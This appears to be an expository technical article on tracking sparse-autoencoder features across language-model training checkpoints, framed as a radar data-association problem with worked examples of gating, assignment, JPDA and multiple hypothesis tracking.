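# Matching Learned Features Across Training Checkpoints as a Data Association Problem

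## What is a feature, and why does it lose its label between checkpoints?

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, over many thousands of small steps. Researchers studying this process save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. Within a checkpoint, they can look for features, which are patterns the network represents internally, such as a word being a French verb or a piece of code dealing with logins. Matching features across checkpoints means deciding which feature in one checkpoint corresponds to which in the next. Radar engineers face the same problem when they decide which blip on the current sweep belongs to which aircraft from the previous sweep, and they call it data association.

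*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature for user authentication, which responds to both the word "authentication" and the function name "getRole()". Suppose a researcher finds a detector for this concept in the finished version of Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters from the research group EleutherAI, and it is number 512 in her list of several thousand detectors. She wants to know when the model acquired the concept. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints of the model, from step 0 to step 143,000, but she can't trace the feature by looking up number 512 in each one. If she makes a fresh list for every checkpoint, number 512 will usually detect something else, and the authentication detector, if there is one, could be anywhere in the list.

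### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer, for one token in one context. In Pythia-410M, each activation is a list of 1,024 numbers.

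We can't assume that each of the 1,024 numbers stands for one thing. Single neurons are often "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In the residual stream, there is little reason to expect features to line up with individual coordinates at all, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. For example, they looked for the coordinate that best represents an apostrophe in a small Pythia model and found that it carried different information at different strengths of activation.

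A likely cause is superposition: the model has more features than it has dimensions. A space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 mutually perpendicular directions, so a model with more features than that must let their directions overlap, and features that are active together then disturb each other a little. The model can afford this as long as features are sparse, meaning that nearly all of them are off at any given token. On this picture an activation $x$ is a sum of a few feature directions,

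$$x = \sum_j a_j\, g_j ,$$

where $g_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and almost all the coefficients $a_j$ are zero. Nobody knows the $g_j$ in advance, or how many there are. Recovering them from a large sample of activations is a problem with a long history outside language models, sparse dictionary learning.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for it is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the activations of one model at one layer. It has two halves. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

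$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}} .$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a direction. For each row, the encoder measures how far the activation points in that direction, adds a bias, and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The result is $z$, a list of $n$ numbers called latents, where $n$ is usually much larger than the dimension of $x$. The second equation is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation by summing the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each weighted by how active its latent is. Column $i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$.

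Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the latents' activations. Each active latent raises the loss, so the dictionary learns to rebuild each activation from a few latents. The researcher picks $\lambda$ to trade accuracy against sparsity. Halving every entry of $z$ and doubling the length of every decoder column would reduce the penalty without making the dictionary any sparser. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by holding every direction in the dictionary at a fixed length, as do Xu and colleagues.

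The L1 penalty has another defect, which is that it shrinks all active latents toward zero, including those with the right value already. Gao and colleagues avoid it with an encoder that keeps the $k$ largest latents and zeroes the rest,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big),$$

which leaves only the reconstruction error to minimise. With this design they trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. Part of such a dictionary can go to waste. In their experiments up to 90% of latents were dead, which they define as no activation in 10 million tokens, until they took countermeasures that brought the share down to 7% in the largest dictionary.

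### Features and latents

The $g_j$ belong to the model and the latents belong to the dictionary. Many papers use the word "feature" for both, which causes little confusion with a single checkpoint but makes claims about many checkpoints ambiguous. For example, "a feature appeared at step 20,000" can mean that the model began to represent something at that step, or that the dictionary for that step happened to be the first with a latent for it.

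Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the network's unknown features from a dictionary's latents, and want a dictionary in which every network feature has a latent with nearly the same direction. Nobody can check this directly because the network features can't be observed, and there are signs that it holds only in part. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute, so the reconstructions leave out something that GPT-4 uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same activations from different random starting weights and got partly different sets of latents. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations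 rather than an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

A latent is therefore related to a feature roughly as a radar blip is to an aircraft. Rain can cause a blip when there is no aircraft, and an aircraft can cross the radar's sweep without causing one.

### Why the numbers mean nothing

Take a trained dictionary and shuffle its latents. In symbols, let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector, and replace the weights by

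$$W'_{\text{enc}} = P\,W_{\text{enc}}, \qquad b'_{\text{enc}} = P\,b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad W'_{\text{dec}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,P^{\top} .$$

ReLU acts on each entry separately, so the new latents are the old ones in a new order, $z' = Pz$. The reconstruction is then

$$W'_{\text{dec}}\, z' + b_{\text{pre}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,P^{\top}P\,z + b_{\text{pre}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}} = \hat{x},$$

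because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity. The L1 penalty is a sum, and a sum does not depend on order. TopK picks the largest entries wherever they stand, so the argument covers it too. The shuffled dictionary computes the same function at the same loss, and, as Paulo and Belrose put it, contains the same features up to an irrelevant symmetry, although its weight matrices may look quite different.

Training therefore doesn't favour any particular order. A dictionary with 32,768 latents, the size Paulo and Belrose use for much of their work, has 32,768! equivalent orderings, a number with more than 130,000 digits. The random starting weights determine which one results. Even if two separately trained dictionaries contained the same latents in unrelated orders, on average only one latent would have the same number in both, regardless of dictionary size.

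The model's own coordinates keep their labels during a training run. Coordinate 300 of the residual stream at step 5,000 is the same coordinate at step 6,000, because training changes the weights in place and never reorders them. Features lose their labels because each checkpoint gets a new dictionary. One remedy, used by Xu and colleagues, is to initialize each dictionary with the weights of the previous checkpoint's dictionary. Latent 512 then starts out as the previous latent 512, but further training can move it to a different feature while its number stays the same. Another remedy is a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on several checkpoints together, with one shared set of latents.

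Without a remedy of this kind, the researcher has to compare latents by their content, using either decoder direction or firing pattern (the inputs on which a latent is active, and how strongly). This can work because the model changes gradually. Xu and colleagues show that one step of gradient descent moves an activation by at most about $\eta L G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ bounds the size of the gradient and $L$ bounds how sharply activations respond to the weights. They add that real training may depart from these assumptions. The bound also covers only a single step, while later Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which makes it a thousand times looser. Neighbouring checkpoints will mostly resemble each other, but the bound doesn't guarantee that a given feature will stay similar.

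### What a tracker should deliver, and to whom

Deciding that latents from different checkpoints stand for the same feature is an association, and a chain of associations is a track. When several latents compete for the same partner, choosing among them becomes what mathematicians call an assignment problem. For the authentication example, a good set of tracks would let the researcher read off:

- the birth, the first checkpoint at which any latent for authentication exists;
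- the continuations, the latent that carries the feature on at each later checkpoint, under whatever number;
- a split, if one latent gives way to several, perhaps one for login code and one for English prose about passwords;
- a merge, if several such latents give way to one;
- a change of meaning, if the feature at first responds only to the token "authentication" and later to login code in which the word never occurs;
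- the death, if the feature drops out before training ends.

Each of these is supposed to be a fact about the model, but a wrong association can produce a false record of any of them. If the tracker fails to match the authentication latent at one checkpoint, it records a death and then a birth where the model had a single continuous feature. If it matches that latent to a neighbouring one for, say, database queries, it makes an error called an identity switch and records a change of meaning that never took place.

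Researchers who study training dynamics have the most obvious use for matching features across checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tests hypotheses about the timing and order in which abilities emerge, using about 20 checkpoints from each of several open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. For features, such questions are about births, meaning when each feature first appears. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studies how the unembedding, the matrix that turns a model's final activations into scores for the next token, changes during training. It uses dictionaries that span 32 checkpoints each of three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B. In the Pythia runs, 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 10,000 out of 143,000, which is a reasonable choice if much of the change happens early but leaves wide gaps later.

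Safety auditors have a different reason to track features. Cunningham and colleagues present their work partly as a defence against AI systems that might deceive people, and Paulo and Belrose describe researchers' hope of listing all of a model's features to verify, for instance, that the model will never lie. A list of the finished model's features would show that a worrying feature is there. Tracking that feature across checkpoints would also show when it appeared, and if the order of the training data is public, an auditor could look up what the model was training on at the time. According to Ai2, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which publishes the OLMo models, outsiders have already used open models, data and code to find problems such as unintended behaviors.

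### Which models publish their checkpoints

All of this depends on developers releasing intermediate checkpoints as well as final weights, and most don't. The 2025 revision of Xu and colleagues' paper includes a table of what was available. Seven model families had public intermediate checkpoints, LLaMA-3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 had none, and the makers of OPT shared theirs only with selected researchers on request.

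The list has grown since. Ai2's *Olmo 3*, from November 2025, came with every stage, checkpoint and dataset, which Ai2 calls the whole model flow. A month later, *K2-V2* (2025), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, announced the release of its full training history. The Swiss Apertus models, described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), reach 70 billion parameters. Three small or mid-sized releases followed at the end of 2026. In *SwaFlow*, Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026) released models that generate text by removing noise, along with conventional counterparts trained on the same data. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents a successor to Pythia, and OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* is the first model from a European consortium.

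| Model family | Parameters | Public checkpoints | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 154 | Xu and colleagues |
| Stanford CRFM GPT-2 | 124M, 355M | 609 | Xu and colleagues |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | about 1,454 | Xu and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B | about 964 | Xu and colleagues |
| Amber | 7B | 360 | Xu and colleagues |
| Crystal | 7B | 143 | Xu and colleagues |
| BLOOM | 176B | 21 | Xu and colleagues |
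| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | from every training stage | Ai2 |
| Apertus 1.0 and 1.5 | 8B, 70B | intermediate checkpoints of both | *Apertus 1.5* |
| SwaFlow | 150M to 3B | 386 across all runs | Oba and colleagues |
| Olmicro | 275M to 2.7B | 1,707 across five sizes | Ai2 |
| Prelude | 9B | saved every 2,400 steps | OpenEuroLLM |

Some checkpoints from post-training, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, are also public. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses them for every post-training stage of Ai2's Tülu 3.1, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 only 60 steps apart. These may matter more to an auditor than pretraining checkpoints. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 Pythia training runs, for a total of ten random seeds at each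 of five sizes, so researchers can check whether a feature's birth at some step is typical of the training recipe or an accident of one run.

Feature tracking is still limited by model size. Checkpoints exist for models of 70 and 176 billion parameters, but tracking requires activations, and usually a dictionary, for every checkpoint. Xu and colleagues stopped at 1.4 billion parameters, partly because of the cost. Published feature-tracking studies go up to about 7 billion, and the strongest models of 2026 are closed, so findings about how features change during training come only from small open models.

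The spacing between checkpoints is easier to fix. SwaFlow's public checkpoints are mostly 40 billion tokens apart, and a feature could form, split and vanish within that gap. But Oba and colleagues released full training states, including the optimizer state and data position, and their code regenerates the data order. Anyone who loses a feature's track between two checkpoints can restart training from the earlier one and save as many intermediate checkpoints as disk space allows.

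## How does multi-target tracking decide which detection belongs to which object?

A surveillance radar sweeps the sky every few seconds. Each sweep produces a list of detections, which are positions where the returning echo exceeded a threshold. *Multitarget Tracking* (Vo, Mallick and colleagues, 2015) describes a sweep in which five aircraft produce three detections. One aircraft returns no detectable echo (a missed detection), and two others fly so close together that they share a single detection. Noise and clutter add three false alarms, so the tracker receives six unlabeled points. From a series of such lists, it has to estimate how many aircraft there are and where each has been. Data association is the step that sorts the points into tracks and false alarms.

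The vocabulary carries over to checkpoints fairly well:

| Tracking term | In radar | In a series of checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Frame (or scan) | one sweep | one checkpoint |
| Target | an aircraft | a feature |
| Detection | an echo above the threshold | a latent in that checkpoint's dictionary |
| Missed detection | an aircraft with no echo | a feature with no latent |
| False alarm | an echo from noise or clutter | a latent that corresponds to no feature |
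| Prediction | the position a motion model gives | usually the old latent, unchanged |
| Gate | a region around the predicted position | a minimum similarity |
| Starting a track | several detections in a few sweeps | a birth, often after one unmatched latent |
| Ending a track | several misses in a row | a death, often after one miss |

### Prediction, gating and track management

When a new sweep arrives, a typical tracker first predicts where each known aircraft should be. It uses a motion model such as

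$$x_{k+1} = F x_k + w_k ,$$

where $x_k$ holds the aircraft's position and velocity at sweep $k$, $F$ moves the position forward by one interval's worth of velocity, and $w_k$ is a random disturbance. This gives a predicted detection $\hat{z}$ and a matrix $S$ that describes how large the prediction error is likely to be, and in which directions.

Next comes gating, which rules out detections too far from the prediction. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1975), in *Tracking in a Cluttered Environment With Probabilistic Data Association*, keep a detection $z$ for a given track only if

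$$(z-\hat{z})^{\top} S^{-1} (z-\hat{z}) \le \gamma .$$

The left side measures the distance in units of the expected error, so the gate is wider where the prediction is less certain. If the errors are normally distributed, this quantity follows a chi-squared distribution, and we can look up the $\gamma$ that gives a chosen probability of rejecting the correct detection. Bar-Shalom and Tse use a 99% region as their standard gate.

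The tracker then associates the surviving detections with tracks and moves each track's estimate toward its detection. Some detections and tracks are left over. A leftover detection starts a tentative track, which the operator doesn't see until more detections confirm it. Under the usual rules, listed in Coraluppi (2024), the tracker confirms a track after M detections in N sweeps and drops it after K misses. With a typical setting of three detections in five sweeps, a single false alarm won't appear on the screen as an aircraft.

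In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) built a simple tracker of this kind for features in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder at each of seven checkpoints and ran the same 20,000 token positions through all of them. The similarity of two latents is the correlation between their activations on those positions, and the gate is 0.5. An unmatched latent that has newly become active counts as a birth.

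This matching procedure differs from radar tracking in two ways. First, a track ends at the first missing match, so a single missed detection can produce a false death. Stecher and colleagues do, however, require a feature to be stable at four of six checkpoints before they call it persistent, which resembles M-of-N confirmation. Second, the gate stays at 0.5 whether the checkpoints are 1,000 or 40,000 steps apart, whereas a radar gate would widen over the longer gap because the prediction gets worse. Nobody has an error distribution for features, so there is no table for looking up the probability that a gate of 0.5 rejects a correct match.

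### The assignment problem

Several tracks often compete for the same detection. The standard model in tracking lets each target produce at most one detection and each detection come from at most one target, so the tracker can't settle each track separately. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between old latent $i$ and new latent $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if we match them and 0 if we don't. With $n$ latents on each side, the linear assignment problem is

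$$\max_{x}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}\,x_{ij}
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\sum_{j} x_{ij}=1,\ \ \sum_{i} x_{ij}=1,\ \ x_{ij}\in\{0,1\}.$$

The constraints match old latents to new ones one to one. There are $n!$ such matchings, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows as $n^3$. Trackers that solve this problem again at each sweep are called global nearest neighbour trackers.

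In radar, the entries are usually derived from likelihoods. Popp, Pattipati and Bar-Shalom (2001), in *m-Best S-D Assignment Algorithm with Application to Multitarget Tracking*, use the negative logarithm of a ratio, which is the likelihood of the detections if they come from one target divided by their likelihood if they are all spurious. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the assignment with the lowest total is also the most probable one under the model's assumptions. A sum of cosines or correlations has no such interpretation, so the "optimal" assignment for latents is the one with the highest total similarity, which may not be the most probable history.

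### One table, three histories

Suppose an earlier checkpoint has latents A, B and C, a later one has X, Y and Z, and their similarities are as follows.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| **B** | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **C** | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The gate is 0.5. Greedy matching takes the pair with the highest similarity in the table, A-X, then removes its row and column and repeats. The highest remaining similarity is 0.35, for C-Z, which is below the gate, so greedy matching stops with one match.

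Optimal assignment leaves out the best pair, A-X, to get a higher total. It chooses A-Y, B-X and C-Z, which add up to 0.85 + 0.88 + 0.35 = 2.08. Without the gate, greedy matching would choose A-X, C-Z and B-Y, for a total of 1.55. After optimal assignment, the gate removes C-Z, which leaves two matches, A-Y and B-X.

Nearest neighbour lets every old latent choose its best partner without regard to the others. A and B both choose X.

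| Rule | Matches that pass the gate | Recorded history |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | A-X | A continues as X; B dies; Y is born |
| Optimal assignment | A-Y, B-X | A continues as Y; B continues as X |
| Nearest neighbour | A-X, B-X | A and B merge into X; Y is born |

In all three histories C dies and Z is born. The rest depends on the matching rule, and we can't determine from the similarities alone which history is true. Nearest neighbour also gives a different history when we run it backwards. If we start from X, Y and Z and look for their matches among the old latents, X and Y both match A, so the record shows A splitting in two while B dies.

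With three latents, we could confirm the optimum by checking all six assignments, but the Hungarian algorithm has a quicker test. It gives each latent a number such that no pair's similarity exceeds the sum of that pair's two numbers. No assignment's total similarity can then exceed the sum of all the numbers. In the example, the condition holds with 0.85 for A, 0.83 for B, 0.35 for C, 0.05 for X, and zero for Y and Z. These numbers add up to 2.08, so an assignment that reaches 2.08 must be optimal. The algorithm adjusts the numbers and the matching in turn until the two totals are equal.

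The order of gating and assignment also matters. Stecher and colleagues solve the assignment first, then apply the gate. Suppose old latents A and B and new latents X and Y have similarities A-X 0.55, A-Y 0.45, B-X 0.45 and B-Y 0.05, and the gate lies between 0.45 and 0.55. The assignment with the highest total is A-Y plus B-X, at 0.90, but both matches then fail the gate. Applying the gate first would leave A-X as the only candidate, so A would be matched to X. Popp and colleagues handle missed detections within the optimisation by adding to each list a dummy detection that any number of targets can share. The solver can then leave a latent unmatched if that scores better than a poor match.

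The evidence so far on how often such conflicts arise in real dictionaries comes from dictionaries trained with different random seeds on a single model. Paulo and Belrose compared the Hungarian algorithm with nearest neighbour on dictionaries for Pythia-160M. Average similarity was only slightly higher under nearest neighbour, and the latents that gained from it were matched to a partner that another latent already had, as B is in the example. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses nearest neighbour because it needs much less computation, and reports that the Hungarian algorithm yields nearly the same set of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978 (intersection size divided by union size).

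This is reassuring for measuring what share of latents has a counterpart, but less reassuring for tracing their histories. In the three-by-three example, nearest neighbour and optimal assignment both find partners for A and B and for no other old latent, yet only one of the resulting histories has a merge. Small disagreements can also add up over a long chain of checkpoints.

### Weighted averages over assignments

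Greedy matching, nearest neighbour and optimal assignment each choose a single pairing of detections with objects. Hendeby and Karlsson (2019), in *Target Tracking Le 5*, call this a hard decision and contrast it with the soft decision of probabilistic data association.

Bar-Shalom and Tse introduced the soft version for a single target surrounded by false alarms. For each of the $m$ detections in the gate, they compute the probability that it is the correct one,

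$$\beta_i = \frac{f(z_i)}{b+\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(z_j)}, \qquad \beta_0 = \frac{b}{b+\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(z_j)} .$$

Here $f(z_i)$ is the probability density of a correct detection at that position, and $\beta_0$ is the probability that none of the detections is correct. The constant $b$ increases with the density of detections in the gate and with the chance that the correct one is missing. The filter updates the track with the average of all the detections, weighted by $\beta_i$. Its stated uncertainty grows when the detections are far apart. With four detections in the gate, the method takes only 1.8 times as much computation as a standard filter. In simulations it was notably better at keeping track of the target than a filter that always uses the nearest detection.

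Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) extends this to several targets. It lists every combination of matches that respects the one-to-one rule and computes the probability of each. The probability of a given match is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations that contain it. In the example, three pairs pass the gate: A-X, A-Y and B-X. They allow five combinations: no match, each pair alone, and A-Y together with B-X. Suppose the last has probability 0.6, A-X alone has 0.3 and B-X alone has 0.1. Then A continues as Y with probability 0.6, continues as X with probability 0.3, and has no successor with probability 0.1. B continues as X with probability 0.7 and has no successor with probability 0.3, so a researcher could conclude only that B may have died.

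The number of combinations grows exponentially with the numbers of targets and detections, and the basic method assumes that the number of targets is known. Blom and Bloem (2000), in *Probabilistic Data Association Avoiding Track Coalescence*, describe JPDA as very effective against clutter and missed detections but prone to coalescing neighbouring tracks. If two aircraft fly side by side, each track averages over both detections, and the tracks drift together. For latents, an average of the decoder directions of X and Y might represent neither, so it would be safer to report the probabilities without averaging the directions.

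The closest relative of JPDA in work on dictionaries comes from Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*. They give each latent a mass, its share of the dictionary's total energy (the mean square of its activation), and look for the cheapest way to transport the mass of one dictionary onto the other:

$$P_\varepsilon = \arg\min_{P}\ \sum_{j,k} c_{jk}P_{jk} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,a\otimes b).$$

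The cost $c_{jk}$ is low when latents $j$ and $k$ are similar. The rows of $P$ must sum to the masses $a$ of the first dictionary and the columns to the masses $b$ of the second. The second term spreads the mass over more partners as $\varepsilon$ increases. Dividing $P_{jk}$ by $a_j$ gives the fraction of latent $j$'s mass that goes to latent $k$.

A JPDA probability of 0.6 means that we are unsure which single partner is correct, while a transported fraction of 0.6 can mean that the latent's role is split among several partners. Transport also has no dummy partner, so all of a latent's mass has to go to real partners, even if the feature has vanished. Suvorikova and colleagues deal with this by measuring how much of the mass goes to partners below a cost threshold, which is in effect a gate. Their experiments compare dictionaries from different seeds on four language models, but don't follow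 features through training.

### Deferring the decision

Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps several possible histories of which detection belonged to which object, and uses later frames to choose among them. Donald Reid published the method in 1979. In a 2019 retrospective with Chee-Yee Chong and Shozo Mori, in the Journal of Advances in Information Fusion's *Special Issue on Multiple-Hypothesis Tracking*, he traces it to naval surveillance in the 1970s. Ship sightings were sparse and position alone seldom identified a ship, so it made sense to postpone the decision until better identifying information came in.

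For each history it keeps, the tracker enumerates every explanation of the new detections. A detection may continue an existing track, start a new one or be a false alarm, and an existing track may go undetected. Bayes' rule then updates the probability of each history. Vo and colleagues work through a case with two tracks and three detections, where the gate allows two detections for the first track and three for the second. Either track may also be missed, so there are 3 × 4 = 12 combinations. Two of them use the same detection twice, so ten remain after one sweep, and each of these branches again on the next.

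Practical trackers limit this growth by deleting improbable histories, combining similar ones, and dividing the scene into clusters that share no detections. Most also treat any decision more than a few sweeps old as final. Vo and colleagues cite many studies in which the method does significantly better than global nearest neighbour and JPDA when signals are weak or targets are close together, though it requires much more computation.

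Multidimensional assignment states the problem for $S$ frames at once. A candidate track is a tuple $(i_1,\dots,i_S)$ with one detection from each frame, where index 0 stands for a miss. Each tuple has a cost $c$, and $\rho$ is 1 for the tuples we select:

$$\min_{\rho}\ \sum_{i_1=0}^{n_1}\cdots\sum_{i_S=0}^{n_S} c_{i_1\dots i_S}\,\rho_{i_1\dots i_S},$$

subject to every real detection appearing in exactly one selected tuple. With two frames this is the ordinary assignment problem plus dummies. From three frames on it is NP-hard, even without missed detections or false alarms, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Popp and colleagues report that exact solutions were already impractical for about ten targets and three scans in a dense scene. Greedy shortcuts led to association errors as high as 74%. Lagrangian relaxation did much better. It drops the constraints for all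 but two frames, charges a penalty for breaking them, solves the easy problem that is left, and adjusts the penalties until the solution nearly fits. It also bounds how far the result can be from the optimum, typically within 1 to 2%.

Seven dictionaries of 32,768 latents each would allow about $4\times10^{31}$ tuples, though a gate would eliminate nearly all of them. If a track's score is the sum of similarities between neighbouring checkpoints, and no track may skip a checkpoint, then the matches chosen between checkpoints 1 and 2 don't affect the choice between 2 and 3, so matching all the checkpoints jointly gives the same answer as matching each neighbouring pair separately. Chong, Mori and Reid make the related point that later data cannot reduce the ambiguity when scores depend only on neighbouring pairs. Such problems are also easy, and tracking systems solve them with matching or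 network-flow algorithms on graphs of several hundred thousand nodes.

Deferring the decision helps when scores can compare latents several frames apart. Suppose that a third checkpoint has latents P and Q, which clearly continue X and Y. Direct comparison gives scores of 0.80 for A and P, 0.90 for A and Q, and 0.92 for B and P. These scores support the history in which A became Y and B became X over the greedy one, in which B died. A tracker that had already committed to the greedy history couldn't use them.

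### Where the comparison with radar breaks down

According to Coraluppi, trackers work very well when the data match the modelling assumptions and there are no merged or repeated detections. Dictionaries depart from those assumptions in several ways, besides having features that split across latents.

The detector is itself trained. Whether a feature gets a latent depends on the other latents competing for a place in the dictionary and on the random starting weights, so misses are not independent and their rate is unknown. Radar tracking assumes that misses are independent from sweep to sweep and occur at a known rate. Features also have no accepted motion model that predicts the next decoder direction from the last two, and researchers compare each new latent with the old one as it was. Bar-Shalom and Tse, by contrast, assume that they know the target's dynamics, and they exclude targets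 that manoeuvre.

Scale is another obstacle. Vo and colleagues say that multiple hypothesis tracking easily handles several hundred tracks. For two dictionaries of 32,768 latents, the table of similarities has more than a billion entries, and $n^3$ is about $3.5\times10^{13}$. Gating and clustering would probably split the matching problem into many small ones, since most latents have few plausible partners.

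The unknown number of features is harder to handle. Multiple hypothesis tracking doesn't need the number of targets in advance, but it scores a new track by $\log(\lambda_{\text{new}}/\lambda_{\text{FA}})$, the log ratio of the expected density of new targets to that of false alarms. Radar engineers can estimate both densities from experience with the equipment and the airspace. For a dictionary, nobody knows what fraction of latents correspond to no feature, so there is no principled way to decide whether an unmatched latent is a new feature or a false alarm.

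In other respects, checkpoints are easier to track than radar targets. An air-traffic tracker must report in real time, but a researcher has every checkpoint on disk and can track backwards from the finished model as easily as forwards. She can also run the same sentence through checkpoints 1 and 7 to compare them directly across a long gap, whereas a radar can't repeat a past sweep. If a latent seems to be missing, she can train a second dictionary on the same checkpoint and look again. Each latent also comes with thousands of activations on known text, which provide much more information for matching than a radar detection's range and bearing.

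### What researchers have tried on features

Nearest neighbour and linear assignment are both regularly used to match latents. Suvorikova and colleagues cite studies that apply them across dictionary sizes, random seeds and layers, and Stecher and colleagues apply linear assignment with a gate across checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues say that earlier checkpoint studies relied on crosscoders or inherited dictionary weights, or did not track individual features.

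A brief search for studies that apply JPDA, multiple hypothesis tracking or multidimensional assignment to a model's features returned only papers on video tracking. Full multiple hypothesis tracking may be more than the problem needs. A modest first step would be to let tracks skip a checkpoint, scoring each such link by directly comparing the latents on either side of the gap, so that a latent missing from one checkpoint would not have to count as a death. As long as each link is scored independently, this is still a network-flow problem of the kind that existing solvers handle.

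## What evidence can show that two latents stand for the same feature?

A matching algorithm starts from a table of similarities, and the researcher must choose how to measure them. Two latents can agree in encoder direction $w$, in activation $z(t)$ on each token $t$, or in decoder direction $d$, and still differ in the other two. Researchers also compare latents by their effect on the model's output and by written descriptions of what they respond to.

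### Directions

The most common measure is the cosine of the angle between the decoder directions of latents $i$ and $j$,

$$c_{ij} = \frac{d_i\cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity between two latents' directions can be computed from the weights alone. Among 32,768 random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the closest to a given direction has a cosine of only about 0.13 with it, so a cosine of 0.9 is hardly ever due to chance.

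Decoder cosine doesn't measure when a latent fires. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) copied dictionaries for vision models, keeping the decoder directions but moving the encoder rows to other latents. Each latent had a decoder cosine of 1 with its copy, but removing the copy did not have nearly the same effect on the model as removing the original in any of the 640 pairs tested. A milder version of this can occur in an ordinary dictionary. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes latents whose decoder points in the right direction but whose encoder output is almost never large enough for TopK to select. A tracker that uses decoder cosine would record such a feature as present even though its latent almost never fires.

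Encoder cosine is the same formula with $w$ in place of $d$. It compares the input directions the latents respond to, but leaves out their biases and thresholds. An encoder row also depends on the rest of the dictionary, because it has to screen out other features with overlapping directions. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Encoder weights alone gave poor results, while decoder weights alone worked as well as both together.

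The two cosines are still useful as a check on each other. An EleutherAI blog post comparing two dictionaries for Pythia-160M reports an average similarity of 0.72 for latents that have the same partner under both cosines, and 0.33 for those that have different partners.

### Firing patterns

Stecher and colleagues match latents by the correlation of their activations on the same text:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (z_i(t)-\bar z_i)(z_j(t)-\bar z_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (z_i(t)-\bar z_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (z_j(t)-\bar z_j)^2}} .$$

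Suvorikova and colleagues do not subtract the means. This makes little difference for latents that rarely fire, but a large difference for those that fire often. For example, two unrelated latents that each fire at constant strength on a random half of all tokens have a correlation of 0, but score 0.5 if the means are not subtracted.

Correlation ignores direction, so it works even if the two checkpoints represent a feature along different directions. But it depends on the sample. If every mention of a password in the sample occurs in login code, a latent for passwords and a latent for login code will look alike. Suvorikova and colleagues compared dictionaries for a small story-writing model on stories about animals and about families. In 91 of 120 tests, the share of a latent's energy assigned to a given partner differed significantly between the two topics, although the dictionaries were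 the same.

Rare latents are also hard to match by correlation. A latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens will fire about twice in Stecher and colleagues' sample of 20,000 positions, which is too few for a meaningful correlation. They count a latent as alive only if it is active on at least 0.5% of positions. Their dictionaries for Pythia-160M have 49,152 latents, of which 32 are active at each position, so the average latent is active on about 0.07% of positions. The births and deaths they count are therefore those of latents that fire unusually often.

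A simpler measure is the overlap of the sets of tokens, $T_i$ and $T_j$, on which the latents fire:

$$\mathrm{CI}(i,j)=\frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{|T_i|}, \qquad J(i,j)=\frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{|T_i\cup T_j|}.$$

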